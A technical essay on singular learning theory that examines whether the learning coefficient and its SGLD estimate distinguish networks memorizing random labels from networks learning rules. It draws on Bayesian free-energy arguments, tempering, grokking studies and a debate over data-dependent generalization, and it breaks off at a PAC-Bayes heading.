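In this model, any table with no zeros has a λ of 500, even one in which every input has the same most likely label, so this value doesn't show that the labels are random. The coefficient is high because the model has to set 1,000 numbers separately, whether or not they follow a pattern.

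A fixed table describes the 2016 experiments poorly, because Zhang and colleagues tested their networks on new images, whose labels the networks could not have memorized.

### The training set as the whole distribution

People who claim that random labels have a high learning coefficient are usually thinking of a trained network that has memorized its labels. The claim makes sense if we treat the training set as the entire distribution, a fixed table whose inputs are the training images and whose n examples each have probability 1/n.

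It is also what researchers measure. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near a trained network and recording how far the training loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ [ average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*) ], with β = 1/log n.

L_n is again the training loss and w* is the trained network. For 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620, so an average rise in loss of 0.1 nats gives an estimate λ̂ of 462. If small disturbances spoil what the network has memorized, the loss rises quickly and λ̂ is high.

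The theoretical LLC, however, is defined at a local minimum of the population loss, which is the expected loss on new examples. If the labels are independent of the images, no memorizing solution is such a minimum. Slightly shrinking all the output weights and biases makes the network less confident, which lowers the population loss when the labels are uniformly random. The LLC is therefore not defined at a memorizing solution. The estimator still returns a number there, but it describes the landscape of the training loss.

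Lau and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to using the same data both to find w* and to estimate its coefficient. They saw no harm from this in deep linear networks, where they could compare the estimates with exact values. That is reassuring about the sampling procedure, but a network that has memorized noise is a different case, because it has a low training loss but a high population loss.

We also can't use a memorizing network's λ̂ in the λ/n law to explain why the network fails on new images. If we treat the training set as the whole distribution, a "new example" is another draw from the training set, and the network does very well on those.

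Baygorrea and Gomes measured both sides of this difference on the same networks. They randomized a share of the MNIST training labels and calculated how much a network's predictions revealed about the randomized label once the true class was known. On the training set, this quantity rose as the network memorized the labels. On held-out images with labels newly randomized in the same way, it stayed near zero. The population value must be zero because the noise is independent of the image within each class. They note that the training-set value alone cannot distinguish memorizing individual labels from learning a pattern in the noise. Their conclusions apply to one architecture, two small data sets and synthetic noise.

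### Why Bayesian learning gains nothing by memorizing

If a network can memorize labels that carry no information, would an exact Bayesian learner do so? Most of the answer follows from a counting argument that uses only elementary probability but doesn't come from the literature discussed here.

1. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes.
2. Say that a setting of the weights memorizes a labeling if it gives the whole labeling a probability above one half. The probabilities that one setting gives to all the labelings add up to 1, so it can memorize at most one of them.
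3. The sets of weights that memorize different labelings are therefore disjoint, and their prior probabilities add up to at most 1. The average over all labelings is at most 10^−50,000.
4. The uniform predictor gives every labeling a probability of exactly 10^−50,000. Weights close enough to it to do equally well have a prior probability of roughly n^−λ, so together they contribute about 10^−50,000 × n^−λ to the marginal likelihood.

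A memorizing network gives the observed labels a far higher probability than a network that predicts uniformly, but memorizing networks are so rare that the gain disappears in the average over the prior.

The argument does not depend on what counts as memorizing. Take any region of the weights and add up its contributions to the marginal likelihood over all possible labelings. The total is the region's prior probability, which is at most 1. With uniformly random labels, the average contribution is then at most 10^−n. Since minus the logarithm is a convex function, the expected free energy satisfies

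E[F] ≥ n log 10,

or 115,129 nats for 50,000 images. This holds even if we choose the region after seeing the labels. Individual labelings can do better than the average, but at most one in a thousand can beat 10^−n by a factor of more than a thousand.

Still, the bound doesn't prove that the posterior avoids memorizing solutions. The region around the uniform predictor has a free energy of about n log 10 + λ log n. With λ = 2,309, the second term is 25,000 nats, if we ignore the constant that depends on the prior. Because of this term, memorizing solutions could in principle have a lower free energy, but only under a prior that makes a large share of random networks extremely confident about every image. To give 50,000 labels a joint probability above one half, a network must assign them probabilities with a geometric mean of about 0.99999. Such networks should be very rare under a prior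 that favours moderate weights, but nobody seems to have calculated how rare for a realistic architecture.

Even if memorizing solutions dominated the posterior, the averaged prediction would stay close to uniform. In a small example, we observe labels for three images, with two possible labels each. The prior gives a probability of one half to the uniform predictor and spreads the other half evenly over all fixed tables of labels, including labels for images not yet seen. Whatever the three labels are, the uniform predictor gave them a probability of 1/8, and one table in eight fits them. The posterior is therefore still half uniform predictor and half memorizing tables. For a fourth image, half of the tables that fit give one label and half give the other, so the averaged prediction is 50:50. Attri and Guth's networks behave much like these tables, since each grew confident on new images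 while disagreeing with the others.

When a Bayesian learner uses a real network to predict n random labels one after another, the total expected excess loss of its averaged prediction is at most 1 + log(1/V(1/n)) nats, where V(1/n) is again the prior probability of the weights with K below 1/n. This is because leaving all other weights out of the marginal likelihood can only lower it. The bound holds for every finite n. If V(1/n) is e^−25,000 at n = 50,000, the excess averages at most about half a nat per label, compared with 3.8 nats for the confident predictor.

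Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had earlier made a similar comparison using a logistic regression with 785 parameters. They trained it on 800 MNIST images of zeros and ones, once with true labels and once with random ones. They approximated its marginal likelihood and compared it with that of a null model, which gives each label a probability of one half. With random labels and weak regularization, the logistic regression memorized the training labels perfectly, but its test loss became very large. The null model had the higher marginal likelihood on the random labels at every regularization strength they tried. With true labels, the logistic regression had the higher marginal likelihood once the regularization was strong enough. Its marginal likelihood, computed from the training set alone, was highest where the test loss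 was lowest.

The counting argument explains why the null model was hard to beat on random labels. By the sum rule, no model, however many parameters it has, can do better than the null model on average over all labelings. Smith and Le could not compute the marginal likelihood of deep networks, so they compared those only qualitatively.

True labels can have a free energy below the bound because the bound applies only to the average over all labelings. Suppose a Bayesian network predicts the CIFAR-10 labels one after another with an average log loss of 1 nat per label. The free energy is then 50,000 nats, about 65,000 below that of uniform guessing. Since the probabilities of all labelings add up to 1, at most one labeling in about 10^28,000 can have a free energy this low. Natural labels would have to be among these few, and the counting argument doesn't explain why they would be.

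### How temperature changes the answer

A tempered posterior uses the likelihood raised to a power β, called the inverse temperature. Ordinary Bayesian learning uses β = 1. A larger β, which means a lower temperature, gives more weight to fitting the training data.

In the three-image example, the uniform predictor and the memorizing tables tie at β = 1. At β = 2, the uniform predictor's factor falls from 1/8 to 1/64 while a perfectly fitting table's factor stays at 1, so the odds move from even to 8 to 1 in favour of memorizing. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the odds in favour of memorizing in the same kind of model are 10^(50,000(β − 1)) to 1. That is 10^500 to 1 in favour at β = 1.01 and 10^500 to 1 against at β = 0.99, so a small change in temperature can decide whether the learner memorizes. In a real network, the n^−λ factor and the rarity of very confident networks shift the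 β at which the two tie.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) gives early experimental evidence of such a switch in networks trained with a penalty on the information their weights hold about the data. The strength of the penalty plays the role of temperature. To fit a random label among ten classes, the weights must store ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which lowers the loss by the same amount. Memorizing should therefore reduce the sum of loss and penalty only while the strength is below 1. Networks of several architectures, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, all switched sharply from complete overfitting to underfitting at a strength below 1.

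If we take the results at face value, these networks did not memorize at the temperature of ordinary Bayesian learning, but I don't think this settles the matter.

 The method only approximates the posterior, and a crude approximation can make memorization look more expensive than it is.

*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) bounds the error of tempered posteriors at temperatures low enough for networks to fit random labels. Earlier bounds for these posteriors were the same for true and random labels, so at low temperatures they allowed any error. The new bound instead uses an identity from statistical physics. If we plot the average training error against the inverse temperature, the area under the curve up to a given point equals the free energy there. When a network drawn from the posterior has no training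 error, its true error is, with high probability, at most about twice that area divided by n. The bound is therefore useful when the training error falls while the temperature is still high, because the area is then small.

They tested this on two-label versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 8,000 training images, using a network with two hidden layers. Their inverse temperature multiplies the average loss instead of the total, so ordinary Bayesian learning corresponds to an inverse temperature of 8,000, though only roughly because they used bounded losses. With true MNIST labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at an inverse temperature of only 500. With random labels, it was about 0.1 at 64,000, and the bound at that temperature was correctly above one half.

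The counting argument shows why random labels cannot produce a small area at very low temperatures. As the temperature goes to zero, the area becomes minus the logarithm of the prior probability of the networks that fit perfectly. For random two-valued labels, this quantity averages at least n ln 2, which makes the bound larger than 1. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) likewise states that the error bound for a sampled network is smaller when the networks that fit equally well or better have a larger prior volume.

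The sampling is too coarse for the theorem to apply directly, so the practical bounds need a correction. Maurer and colleagues rescale the area so that the bound for random labels is one half, then use the same factor for the true labels. The resulting bounds were close to the measured test errors, but they say this experimental finding still needs a theoretical explanation.

None of these experiments measured λ. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) studies tempering and the learning coefficient together. It reports abrupt, phase-transition-like changes under tempering in mixture models, reduced-rank regression and overparameterized networks, but these results are not specifically about random labels.

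Temperature also makes the estimated LLC of a memorizing network harder to interpret. The estimator uses β = 1/log n, which is 0.092 for 50,000 examples, or about eleven times the temperature of ordinary Bayesian learning. At that temperature, the uniform predictor's region has a free energy of about 30,000 nats (with λ = 2,309, and again ignoring the constant), while the memorizing region's is at least 115,129 on average. An unconstrained sampler would therefore leave the memorizing solution. Lau and colleagues add a term that pulls the samples back towards w*, so λ̂ describes a neighbourhood that has very little probability under the full tempered posterior.

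### More data than the network can hold

Watanabe's theorems apply to a fixed model as the number of examples grows. Memorization requires the opposite situation, in which the network has more than enough capacity to fit its data.

Two studies measured how much random information transformers can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained transformers on uniformly random data and found that their total storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels, using small transformers of six widths and eight dataset sizes. Storage again reached a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but of only about 0.78 bits per parameter. The two figures come from different tasks, so neither is a universal constant.

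A random label among ten classes takes 3.3 bits to store. If the lower rate applied to the image classifiers of 2016, the smallest of them, with 1.2 million parameters, could store about 280,000 labels, and it had to fit only 50,000. Given 2.8 million random labels, it could store only a tenth of the information in them, and its training loss could not fall much below 2.07 nats. With still more data, the lowest achievable training loss would approach 2.30 nats, which is the loss from assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

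A low λ for independent labels is therefore consistent with a network memorizing 50,000 of them. The λ/n law applies once the dataset is too large for the network to fit the noise in its labels. On smaller datasets, a procedure that only minimizes the training loss can get the full benefit of memorizing. The free energy doesn't reflect that full benefit, because it also depends on how few weight settings achieve it.

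*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorems as correct but argues that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee their accuracy may grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. One of its examples is factorizing a weight matrix whose singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) shrink gradually, as they often do in trained networks. Treating the weak directions as exactly zero gives the wrong growth of the free energy at the sample sizes of interest. The essay concedes that a worst case need not be typical.

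This objection affects the predicted values of λ log n and λ/n for large networks, but not the counting bound or the bound on the averaged prediction, which hold for any number of examples. The qualitative conclusion about random labels is therefore more reliable than these values.

### Does memorization show that gradient descent is not Bayesian?

An exact Bayesian average gives every label nearly equal probability on new images, while SGD returns a single network that makes wrong predictions with high confidence. Participants in an online debate about singular learning theory disagreed about whether this difference means that SGD is nothing like Bayesian sampling.

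Their example was modular addition, where a network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. Networks can learn the general rule, but sometimes they memorize the training examples instead. One participant argued that explaining this requires recognizing that SGD and sampling are very different. The other, who thinks SGD resembles Bayesian sampling quite closely in practice, replied that memorizing solutions have some posterior probability, so a sampler should find them some of the time. The question is whether SGD finds them more often than the posterior predicts, and neither participant offered a measurement of that.

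The reply is sound, but it doesn't settle whether SGD samples from the posterior. One memorizing network is weak evidence against sampling, because a single posterior draw can make confident, wrong predictions even when the average over draws is nearly uniform, as in the three-image example. A test with random labels would have to compare SGD's training loss with the training losses of many posterior samples at β = 1.

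But the reply leaves out temperature. SGD on random labels usually starts from a network whose loss is close to 2.30 nats and moves in directions that lower the training loss, even if they lead to a very small set of weights. It does not compare the prior volume of the memorizing solutions with that of the uniform predictor, though the noise from small batches may give it some preference for large regions. Smith and Le argue that this noise pushes SGD towards regions with a high marginal likelihood, but in the 2016 experiments it was evidently not enough to stop the networks from memorizing.

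Maurer and colleagues suggest viewing SGD as the zero-temperature limit of a sampling algorithm that adds random noise to each step. On that view, SGD could resemble Bayesian sampling and still memorize, because it would be sampling at a much lower temperature than Bayes' theorem prescribes. They say their evidence that the guarantees carry over to SGD is preliminary.

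## What has been measured in memorizing and generalizing networks?

Researchers have estimated the learning coefficient of networks that memorize random tables, networks that learn a rule, and networks that move from memorizing to generalizing during training. The estimates are higher for memorization. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks doing arithmetic, and nobody appears to have published estimates for image classifiers trained on increasing shares of random labels.

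### How researchers obtain λ̂

Computing λ̂ with the formula in the previous section requires sampling weights near a trained network at β = 1/log n. The sampling is the hard part, and Lau and colleagues do it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise.

1. Start from the trained weights w* and record the training loss L_n(w*).
2. Draw a small batch of m training examples and compute how the log-probability of their labels changes with each weight.
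3. Change the weights by Δw = (ε/2) [ (βn/m) Σ ∇log p(y|x, w) + γ(w* − w) ] + noise. The step size is ε, and the noise has variance ε in each weight. The sum pulls the weights towards a lower loss, and the γ term pulls them back towards w*.
4. Repeat this many times, discard the early steps, and average the training loss over the rest.
5. Subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

A bowl-shaped loss shows why this works. Suppose the loss rises as ½hu² at a distance u from w* in some direction. Without the γ term, the samples have variance 1/(nβh) in that direction, so their loss is on average 1/(2nβ) higher than at w*. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, however steep the bowl is. Flat directions add nothing, so with d such curved directions the total is d/2, the correct learning coefficient.

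With the γ term, each direction contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) to λ̂. Steep directions still count for about 1/2, but a direction with nβh = γ counts for only 1/4, and shallower ones for less. So λ̂ also depends on the sampler's settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated λ̂ for the same trained model while varying only γ and the step size, and the results differed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates are comparable only if the settings stay the same.

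### Addition and random tables

The closest thing to a random-label experiment with λ̂ is a project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob at a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023. They trained one-layer networks on addition modulo a prime p. For p = 23, for example, 15 + 12 gives 4. They also trained networks of the same architecture on a random commutative operation, a table that gives every pair of numbers a random answer, the same in either order. The table has no rule beyond that symmetry, so the network has to memorize it. It is a fixed table of labels in the sense of the previous section.

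The networks had between about 500 and 8,000 neurons and were trained on 80% of the table. They used three sizes of architecture, the largest more than three times as big as the smallest, and within each size the number of parameters grew linearly with p. The results below are averages over five runs.

For networks that had learned addition, λ̂ was very nearly linear in p, with a slope about twice the theoretical value for a network with a single circuit. A circuit here is a group of weights that places the numbers on a circle and adds them as angles. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggested that a low loss might require at least two circuits working together, and all their trained networks had at least four. At the largest prime, the number of circuits varied from four to seven between runs, but the values of λ̂ stayed within about 10% of each other. Larger networks had a somewhat higher λ̂, but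 it rose much more slowly than network size.

For the random tables, λ̂ grew roughly with the square of p. Up to p = 25, it was almost equal to the number of memorized entries, apart from a constant offset. The experiments covered multiples of 5 up to 40, but only the results up to 25 were trusted, because the networks could not fit larger tables well and the quadratic curve no longer matched. The addition networks also had a higher final loss for primes above 50. The trusted ranges for the two tasks overlap only between 23 and 25, so there is little data for comparing them at the same p.

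The number of training examples grows quadratically in both tasks, but λ̂ grows quadratically only when the answers are random. A capacity measure that ignores the labels could not show this difference.

The close match with the number of memorized entries is weaker evidence than it looks. If the sampler moves so far from w* that the network guesses uniformly among the p answers, the loss rises from about zero to log p, and the estimate becomes n log p / log n. The table compares this value with the number of distinct entries in the training set. It assumes cross-entropy loss, the usual temperature, and training on 80% of the p² ordered pairs, with a pair and its reverse counted as one entry.

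| p | λ̂ if the sampler reaches uniform guessing | 80% of the distinct entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.7 | 12 |
| 10 | 42.0 | 44 |
| 15 | 93.9 | 96 |
| 20 | 166.2 | 168 |
| 25 | 259.0 | 260 |

The columns are nearly equal because log n is close to 2 log p, so a λ̂ of about one per entry could simply mean that the noise destroyed everything the network had memorized. This calculation is not part of the hackathon study, and it doesn't prove that the sampler reached that point. Even if it did, the contrast with addition would still be real, since the same amount of noise evidently did much less damage to the learned rule.

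Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated λ̂ during training, before the networks had reached a minimum. The sampler tends to move downhill from such points, so they allowed it to move only at right angles to the gradient. They reported that the estimates followed the test loss and reflected the change from memorization to generalization, despite using only training data. A reader of their write-up doubted this because test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, with no corresponding point that the reader could find on the λ̂ curve. The curve did start to climb more steeply, but the falling training loss alone could explain that.

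### Grokking as a move between basins

Cullen and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. They interpret this as a move from a memorizing basin, a region of low training loss with a high LLC, to a generalizing basin with a lower LLC. The number of training examples stays constant, unlike in the Bayesian switch between regions, which happens as data accumulate. Their theory predicts which basin has the higher posterior probability, and they leave the timing of the move to experiment.

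The local learning coefficient (LLC) has a formula for a simple network trained on modular addition with a squared-error loss. The network has 2p inputs, K hidden units that square their input, and p outputs, so each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so only 3p − 1 directions per unit can change the output. If the units are otherwise independent, a generalizing solution has an LLC of λ = ½K(3p − 1).

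For memorization, they assume the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output layer learns. The LLC then lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, provided K is larger than 2p − 1 and much smaller than p². Their main experiment had p = 53 and K = 1,024, which gives the following values.

| Solution | LLC from the formula |
|---|---|
| Memorizing, first layer frozen | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
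| Generalizing, all hidden units independent | 80,896 |
| Half the number of parameters, for comparison | 81,408 |

Taken literally, the formulas contradict the proposed explanation, because they give the memorizing solution the lower LLC. The generalizing value falls below the top of the memorizing range only if the network effectively uses no more than 343 of its 1,024 hidden units. Cullen and colleagues allow for a smaller effective number of units, and describe the generalizing formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. The two formulas also aren't directly comparable, because one ignores the first layer.

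The generalizing value can't be exact for this network. The network has 53² possible inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 output values in total, but the formula gives 161,792 independent directions that change them.

The case for a higher LLC during memorization therefore rests on the measured curves. Cullen and colleagues trained on 40% of the pairs and averaged over 100 random seeds. Training accuracy neared its maximum almost immediately. The estimated LLC rose to a peak, fell while validation accuracy climbed, and eventually leveled off. Similar curves appeared for other values of p, network widths, learning rates and weight decays. Higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalization and lowered the peak.

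These curves partly resolve the doubt about the hackathon result, because λ̂ fell while training accuracy hardly changed. But the loss can change while accuracy stays constant, so the curves don't completely separate λ̂ from the training loss. The memorizing networks here were also trained on correct answers and later learned the rule, unlike a network trained on random labels.

The final λ̂ grew linearly with p, as the formula predicts, and with the width K. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network is more than a narrow one with redundant units added. In the hackathon networks, size had a much weaker effect on λ̂. The two studies used different architectures and sampler settings, and neither study explains why their results differ.

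They also compared λ̂ with an estimate of the total curvature, the sum of h over all directions. The two rose and fell together until the network had generalized, after which the curvature increased while λ̂ continued to fall. They take this as evidence that curvature alone misses part of the complexity. But λ̂ can also fall as total curvature rises when the loss is simply quadratic. At their settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 5, ten directions of curvature 1 give a total curvature of 10 and an expected λ̂ of 4.3. Five directions of curvature 4 give a total of 20 and an expected λ̂ of 2.4.

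### Compression, recurring tasks and images

If a low λ̂ means that many nearby weights work about as well, we should also be able to store the weights less precisely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) on Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints. They compressed models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones (factorization). They measured how much they could compress a model before its loss rose by a set amount.

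Models with a higher estimated LLC (λ̂) were generally harder to compress. For quantization, λ̂ was linearly related to compressibility in bits over a large part of training. This is a useful check on the estimates, because nobody knows the exact LLC of a large transformer. However, the experiments did not compare memorized noise with learned rules, so they provide little evidence about random labels.

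Urdshals and colleagues also proved a theorem that links λ to compression. A two-part code sends a data set by first describing a model and then encoding the data with it. A more precise description of the model takes more bits but shortens the encoded data. When the model class contains the true distribution, there is a two-part code whose total length exceeds that of a code based on the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded term. This is the same penalty as in the free energy, and the theorem likewise applies only for large n.

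Networks can also memorize whole tasks instead of labels. In one experiment, a transformer receives several input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule and has to predict the output for a new input. If training uses only a few rules, the transformer can memorize them and identify which one produced the pairs. With more rules, learning a general method works better. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes earlier work that found a critical number of rules. Transformers trained on fewer rules than this behaved like a Bayesian predictor limited to the rules seen in training, while those trained on more behaved like ridge regression, a standard method for fitting any linear rule.

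*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tracked transformers trained on in-context linear regression and found that movement between memorizing and generalizing was a principal direction of change during training. It attributes the changes to a shifting trade-off between loss and complexity, as measured by the LLC, and reports evidence that both loss and complexity play a leading role. As with a fixed table of labels, memorization isn't a failure here, because the same rules keep recurring.

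Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and varied the training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying part of each update over into the next) all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy. Most of the networks had a training loss close to zero, so λ̂ distinguished between solutions with nearly the same training loss.

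Two studies of label noise in images come close to the missing experiment but measure something else. Baygorrea and Gomes tracked statistical complexity, which is a prediction's entropy multiplied by its distance from the uniform prediction, at different levels of label noise. This describes the network's outputs, not how the loss responds to changes in the weights. When they corrupted up to 40% of the labels in MNIST, average complexity peaked before memorization began, while at higher rates it peaked during memorization.

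*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) trained a ResNet-20, another convolutional network, to 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either 10% random labels or 500 added noise images. In the network trained with noise images, it then kept only the directions in a layer's weights with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how strongly predictions respond to small changes in the weights. With about 45 directions kept in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was already at its best, but accuracy on the memorized noise images was only about 30%. Memorizing the noise images evidently also relied on directions with less influence on predictions.

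The missing experiment on CIFAR-10 will run into the same ceiling on λ̂ as the hackathon study. With 50,000 examples and the usual temperature, a sampler that reaches uniform guessing gives λ̂ ≈ 10,640, whatever the network had memorized. To show that λ̂ tracks the number of random labels, the estimates would have to stay well below that value and come from networks with similar training losses and the same sampler settings.

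### Does λ̂ measure a singularity?

Vaintrob, who co-ran the hackathon study, has since argued that λ̂ usually doesn't measure the learning coefficient. He calls λ̂ a valid and useful measure of the size of a low-loss region. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, he objects to the claim that singularities determine its value. Singularities are places where the set of optimal parameters crosses itself or the loss is unusually flat.

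A small change to the loss can remove an exact singularity. If K = w⁴, then λ = 1/4. If K = w⁴ + 0.001w², then λ = 1/2, because the w² term dominates when w is close enough to zero, however small its coefficient. But at n = 50,000 and the usual temperature, λ̂ for the second function is about 0.26. The estimate describes the shape of the loss at the scale the sampler explores, where the w² term has little effect.

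The losses of real networks contain many such small terms, because their architectures only approximate the functions they learn. In his earlier essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that we should therefore expect their losses to be bowl-shaped in the limit, apart from symmetries that the architecture guarantees, such as rescaling a hidden unit. Those symmetries are exact but have only a small effect. In the 2024 AXRP interview, Murfet agreed that singular learning theory would be of little interest if these built-in symmetries were the only degeneracies, but he thinks there are others. The disagreement is about whether those others are exact enough for the theory's limit to describe them.

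Vaintrob's second argument uses an example with an exact singularity. The network has one input, 128 hidden units with tanh activation (a smooth S-shaped curve) and one output, and the true function is zero. He gave its learning coefficient as 64 and argued that λ̂ stays far below that at any realistic sample size.

The reason comes from writing the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are curves numbered by k that get wigglier as k grows. For a tanh network with moderate weights, the squared size of the kth component falls roughly as e^(−π√k). Components smaller than 1/n hardly affect the loss on n examples, and the even-numbered ones are absent because tanh is an odd function. That leaves about (log n)²/(2π²) components that matter. If each adds at most 1/2 to λ̂, then λ̂ is at most about 3 at n = 50,000. By this rough calculation, λ̂ could not reach 64 before n ≈ 10²².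 Vaintrob's sampling experiment agreed with growth in proportion to (log n)², though he warns that sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable.

A reader pointed out that 64 is wrong, and Vaintrob agreed and said Watanabe had emailed him the same correction. The true coefficient is much lower because the network can also approximate zero with small input weights. If all these weights are below t, successive terms in the power series of the output shrink by a factor of t², so only the first few terms have to cancel. For H hidden units and cancellation of the first i terms, the volume of these weights gives λ ≤ (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2). With H = 128 and i = 11, the bound is about 5.7.

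Vaintrob replied that the correction does not affect his main point. It matters a good deal for his own example, since the same rough calculation would let λ̂ reach 5.7 at about three million examples, which is no longer astronomical. His point holds up better for wider networks. With 10,000 hidden units, the bound on λ is 50, and λ̂ could not reach 50 before about 10¹⁹ examples. The reader also noted that a two-layer linear network behaves differently because its coefficient does not keep growing with width, and Vaintrob accepted this too. None of these replies addresses the argument about small perturbations.

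He allows two exceptions where λ̂ can reflect a real singularity: networks with around 20 parameters or fewer, and highly symmetric tasks on linear networks and shallow quadratic ones. The second may include the network that Cullen and colleagues studied. Even there, their finding that λ̂ grows with width is weak evidence for a singularity, because a rival analysis of modular addition, described in his earlier essay and based on the average behaviour of many neurons, also predicts a fixed contribution from each neuron.

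If Vaintrob is right, the main comparisons still hold. Noise of a given strength still damages memorized tables more than learned addition, and networks with a lower λ̂ are still easier to compress. Both results depend on the loss at a finite distance from the trained weights, and neither requires the set of optimal parameters to have a singularity. But we can't put one measured λ̂ into Watanabe's formulas, λ log n and λ/n, and expect the right free energy or generalization error at another sample size, because λ̂ itself changes with n.

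Estimates of λ̂ at many temperatures can be used to recover the free energy without assuming a singularity. For a posterior confined to one region, λ̂ at inverse temperature β is the rate at which the region's free energy, after subtracting nβL_n(w*), grows with log β. Adding up λ̂ over a range of temperatures therefore gives the change in free energy, much as Maurer and colleagues did with the area under the training-error curve. The comparisons of memorizing and generalizing networks described here mostly used one temperature.

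## Is dependence on the data a strength or a weakness?

The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, which is unknown, so it is fair to ask what use it is. Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on classical learning theory, raised this objection in a comment on *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Jesse Hoogland's introductory post on singular learning theory. Hoogland argues in the post that singularities in the set of lowest-loss parameters determine how well a model generalizes.

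### The exchange

Pathak began by defending the classical theory. VC dimension doesn't count parameters, so it stays the same when many parameter settings produce the same labeling.

Pathak also argued that a theory of generalization should provide a procedure that takes any learning algorithm and predicts whether it will generalize. The procedure can't use the true distribution, because anyone who knew that would have nothing left to learn. Perhaps it needs only a few properties of the distribution that can be estimated from a small sample, but he wanted to see a proof of this. And anyone who has samples can test the model on them instead.

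Hoogland replied that VC theory seeks a worst-case guarantee across a class of models, which is useless when the class can fit noise. For such models, generalization is meaningful only relative to a data distribution, so he considered dependence on the data one of singular learning theory's great strengths. He called the idea that a small sample reveals the relevant properties a "motivating conjecture and deep open problem". He believed something like it must be true, or learning would be impossible.

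Hoogland largely accepted the point about test sets, provided that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. He was more interested in how a model behaves when the distribution changes. Pathak asked whether any theorems covered that case. A commenter pointed to two papers by Watanabe, but Hoogland said his group had published nothing on it yet.

In the random-label experiments, the algorithms Zhang and colleagues tested generalized with true labels but not with random ones, so Hoogland is right that no procedure can predict generalization from the algorithm alone. It doesn't follow that λ can predict it.

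### Predicting, certifying and explaining

Pathak's objection combines three demands. We might want to predict a model's error before seeing any data, to certify it from the training set, or to explain why it is low. Gonon (2026) separates the last two in *Same Model, Same Optimizer*: practitioners certify the error with held-out test sets, while generalization bounds are attempts to explain it.

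Before anyone has seen data, λ gives only a conditional prediction. For the linear network with 10 hidden units, the predicted excess loss is almost twice as large for a true map of rank 10 as for one of rank 0, so we can predict the loss to within a factor of two without knowing the rank. The prediction is much looser for the image classifiers of 2016. If the model contains the truth and the prior is positive there, λ is at most half the number of parameters. For the smallest of these networks, this limits the excess loss to 12 nats, which is far more than the total loss of 2.30 nats from uniform guessing.

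Even if we knew λ exactly, we could not tell from it whether a network classifies images well. The λ/n term measures how close the learner comes to the best prediction the model can make, which may be poor. It leaves out the entropy of the labels and the divergence K₀ that remains at the best parameters. With uniformly random labels, the term can therefore be small while the learner gets nine images in ten wrong. In this theory, the main difference between natural and random labels is in the entropy.

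Pathak is right about certification. With 10,000 held-out images, a standard inequality puts the true error within 1.4 percentage points of the test error, at 95% confidence. The estimate λ̂ has no comparable guarantee. The drawback of a test set is that the network can't train on those images.

Dependence on the data helps λ explain generalization. A good explanation should let us predict how the error would change if the data were different, and no measure that ignores the labels can do this for the random-label experiments. In the linear network, we can make this prediction with λ, because we can describe the rank of the true map without mentioning the network's performance, derive λ from that rank, and calculate how much the error would fall if the rank were lower. Nobody has a description of photographs from which to derive λ, so for an image classifier we can only measure λ̂ after training,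 which is a much weaker kind of explanation.

### Bayesian evidence

Other quantities also depend on the labels, and several of them come with numbers for random ones. The simplest is the marginal likelihood, also called the Bayesian evidence. To compare their logistic regression with the null model of uniform guessing, Smith and Le approximated the logarithm of the evidence ratio, in favour of the null model, as

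C + ½ Σ ln(h_i / r) − N ln k.

C is the total training loss plus the weight penalty, h_i is the curvature of C in the ith direction, r is the strength of the penalty, N is the number of examples and k is the number of classes. A negative value favours the trained model, and the value was negative only with the true labels.

For 800 images and two classes, N ln k is 555 nats. A model that memorizes random labels brings C close to zero, so the log evidence ratio can stay positive only if the curvature term exceeds 555 nats. Across 785 parameters, the geometric mean of the loss's curvature must then be at least four times what the penalty alone would produce. Only a tiny part of the prior fits the random labels that precisely. The true labels evidently allowed a looser fit at some penalty strengths.

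The evidence also separates true labels from random ones more clearly than the margin, a simpler measure that Smith and Le tried, which is the distance between the training images and the decision boundary. Under a weak penalty, the margin was on average only about 50% larger with true labels than with random ones. Rescaling the weights can change the curvature arbitrarily, but the penalty changes to compensate, so the evidence stays the same. The evidence shows which of two models made the training labels more probable, but it does not bound the error.

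### PAC-Bayes bounds

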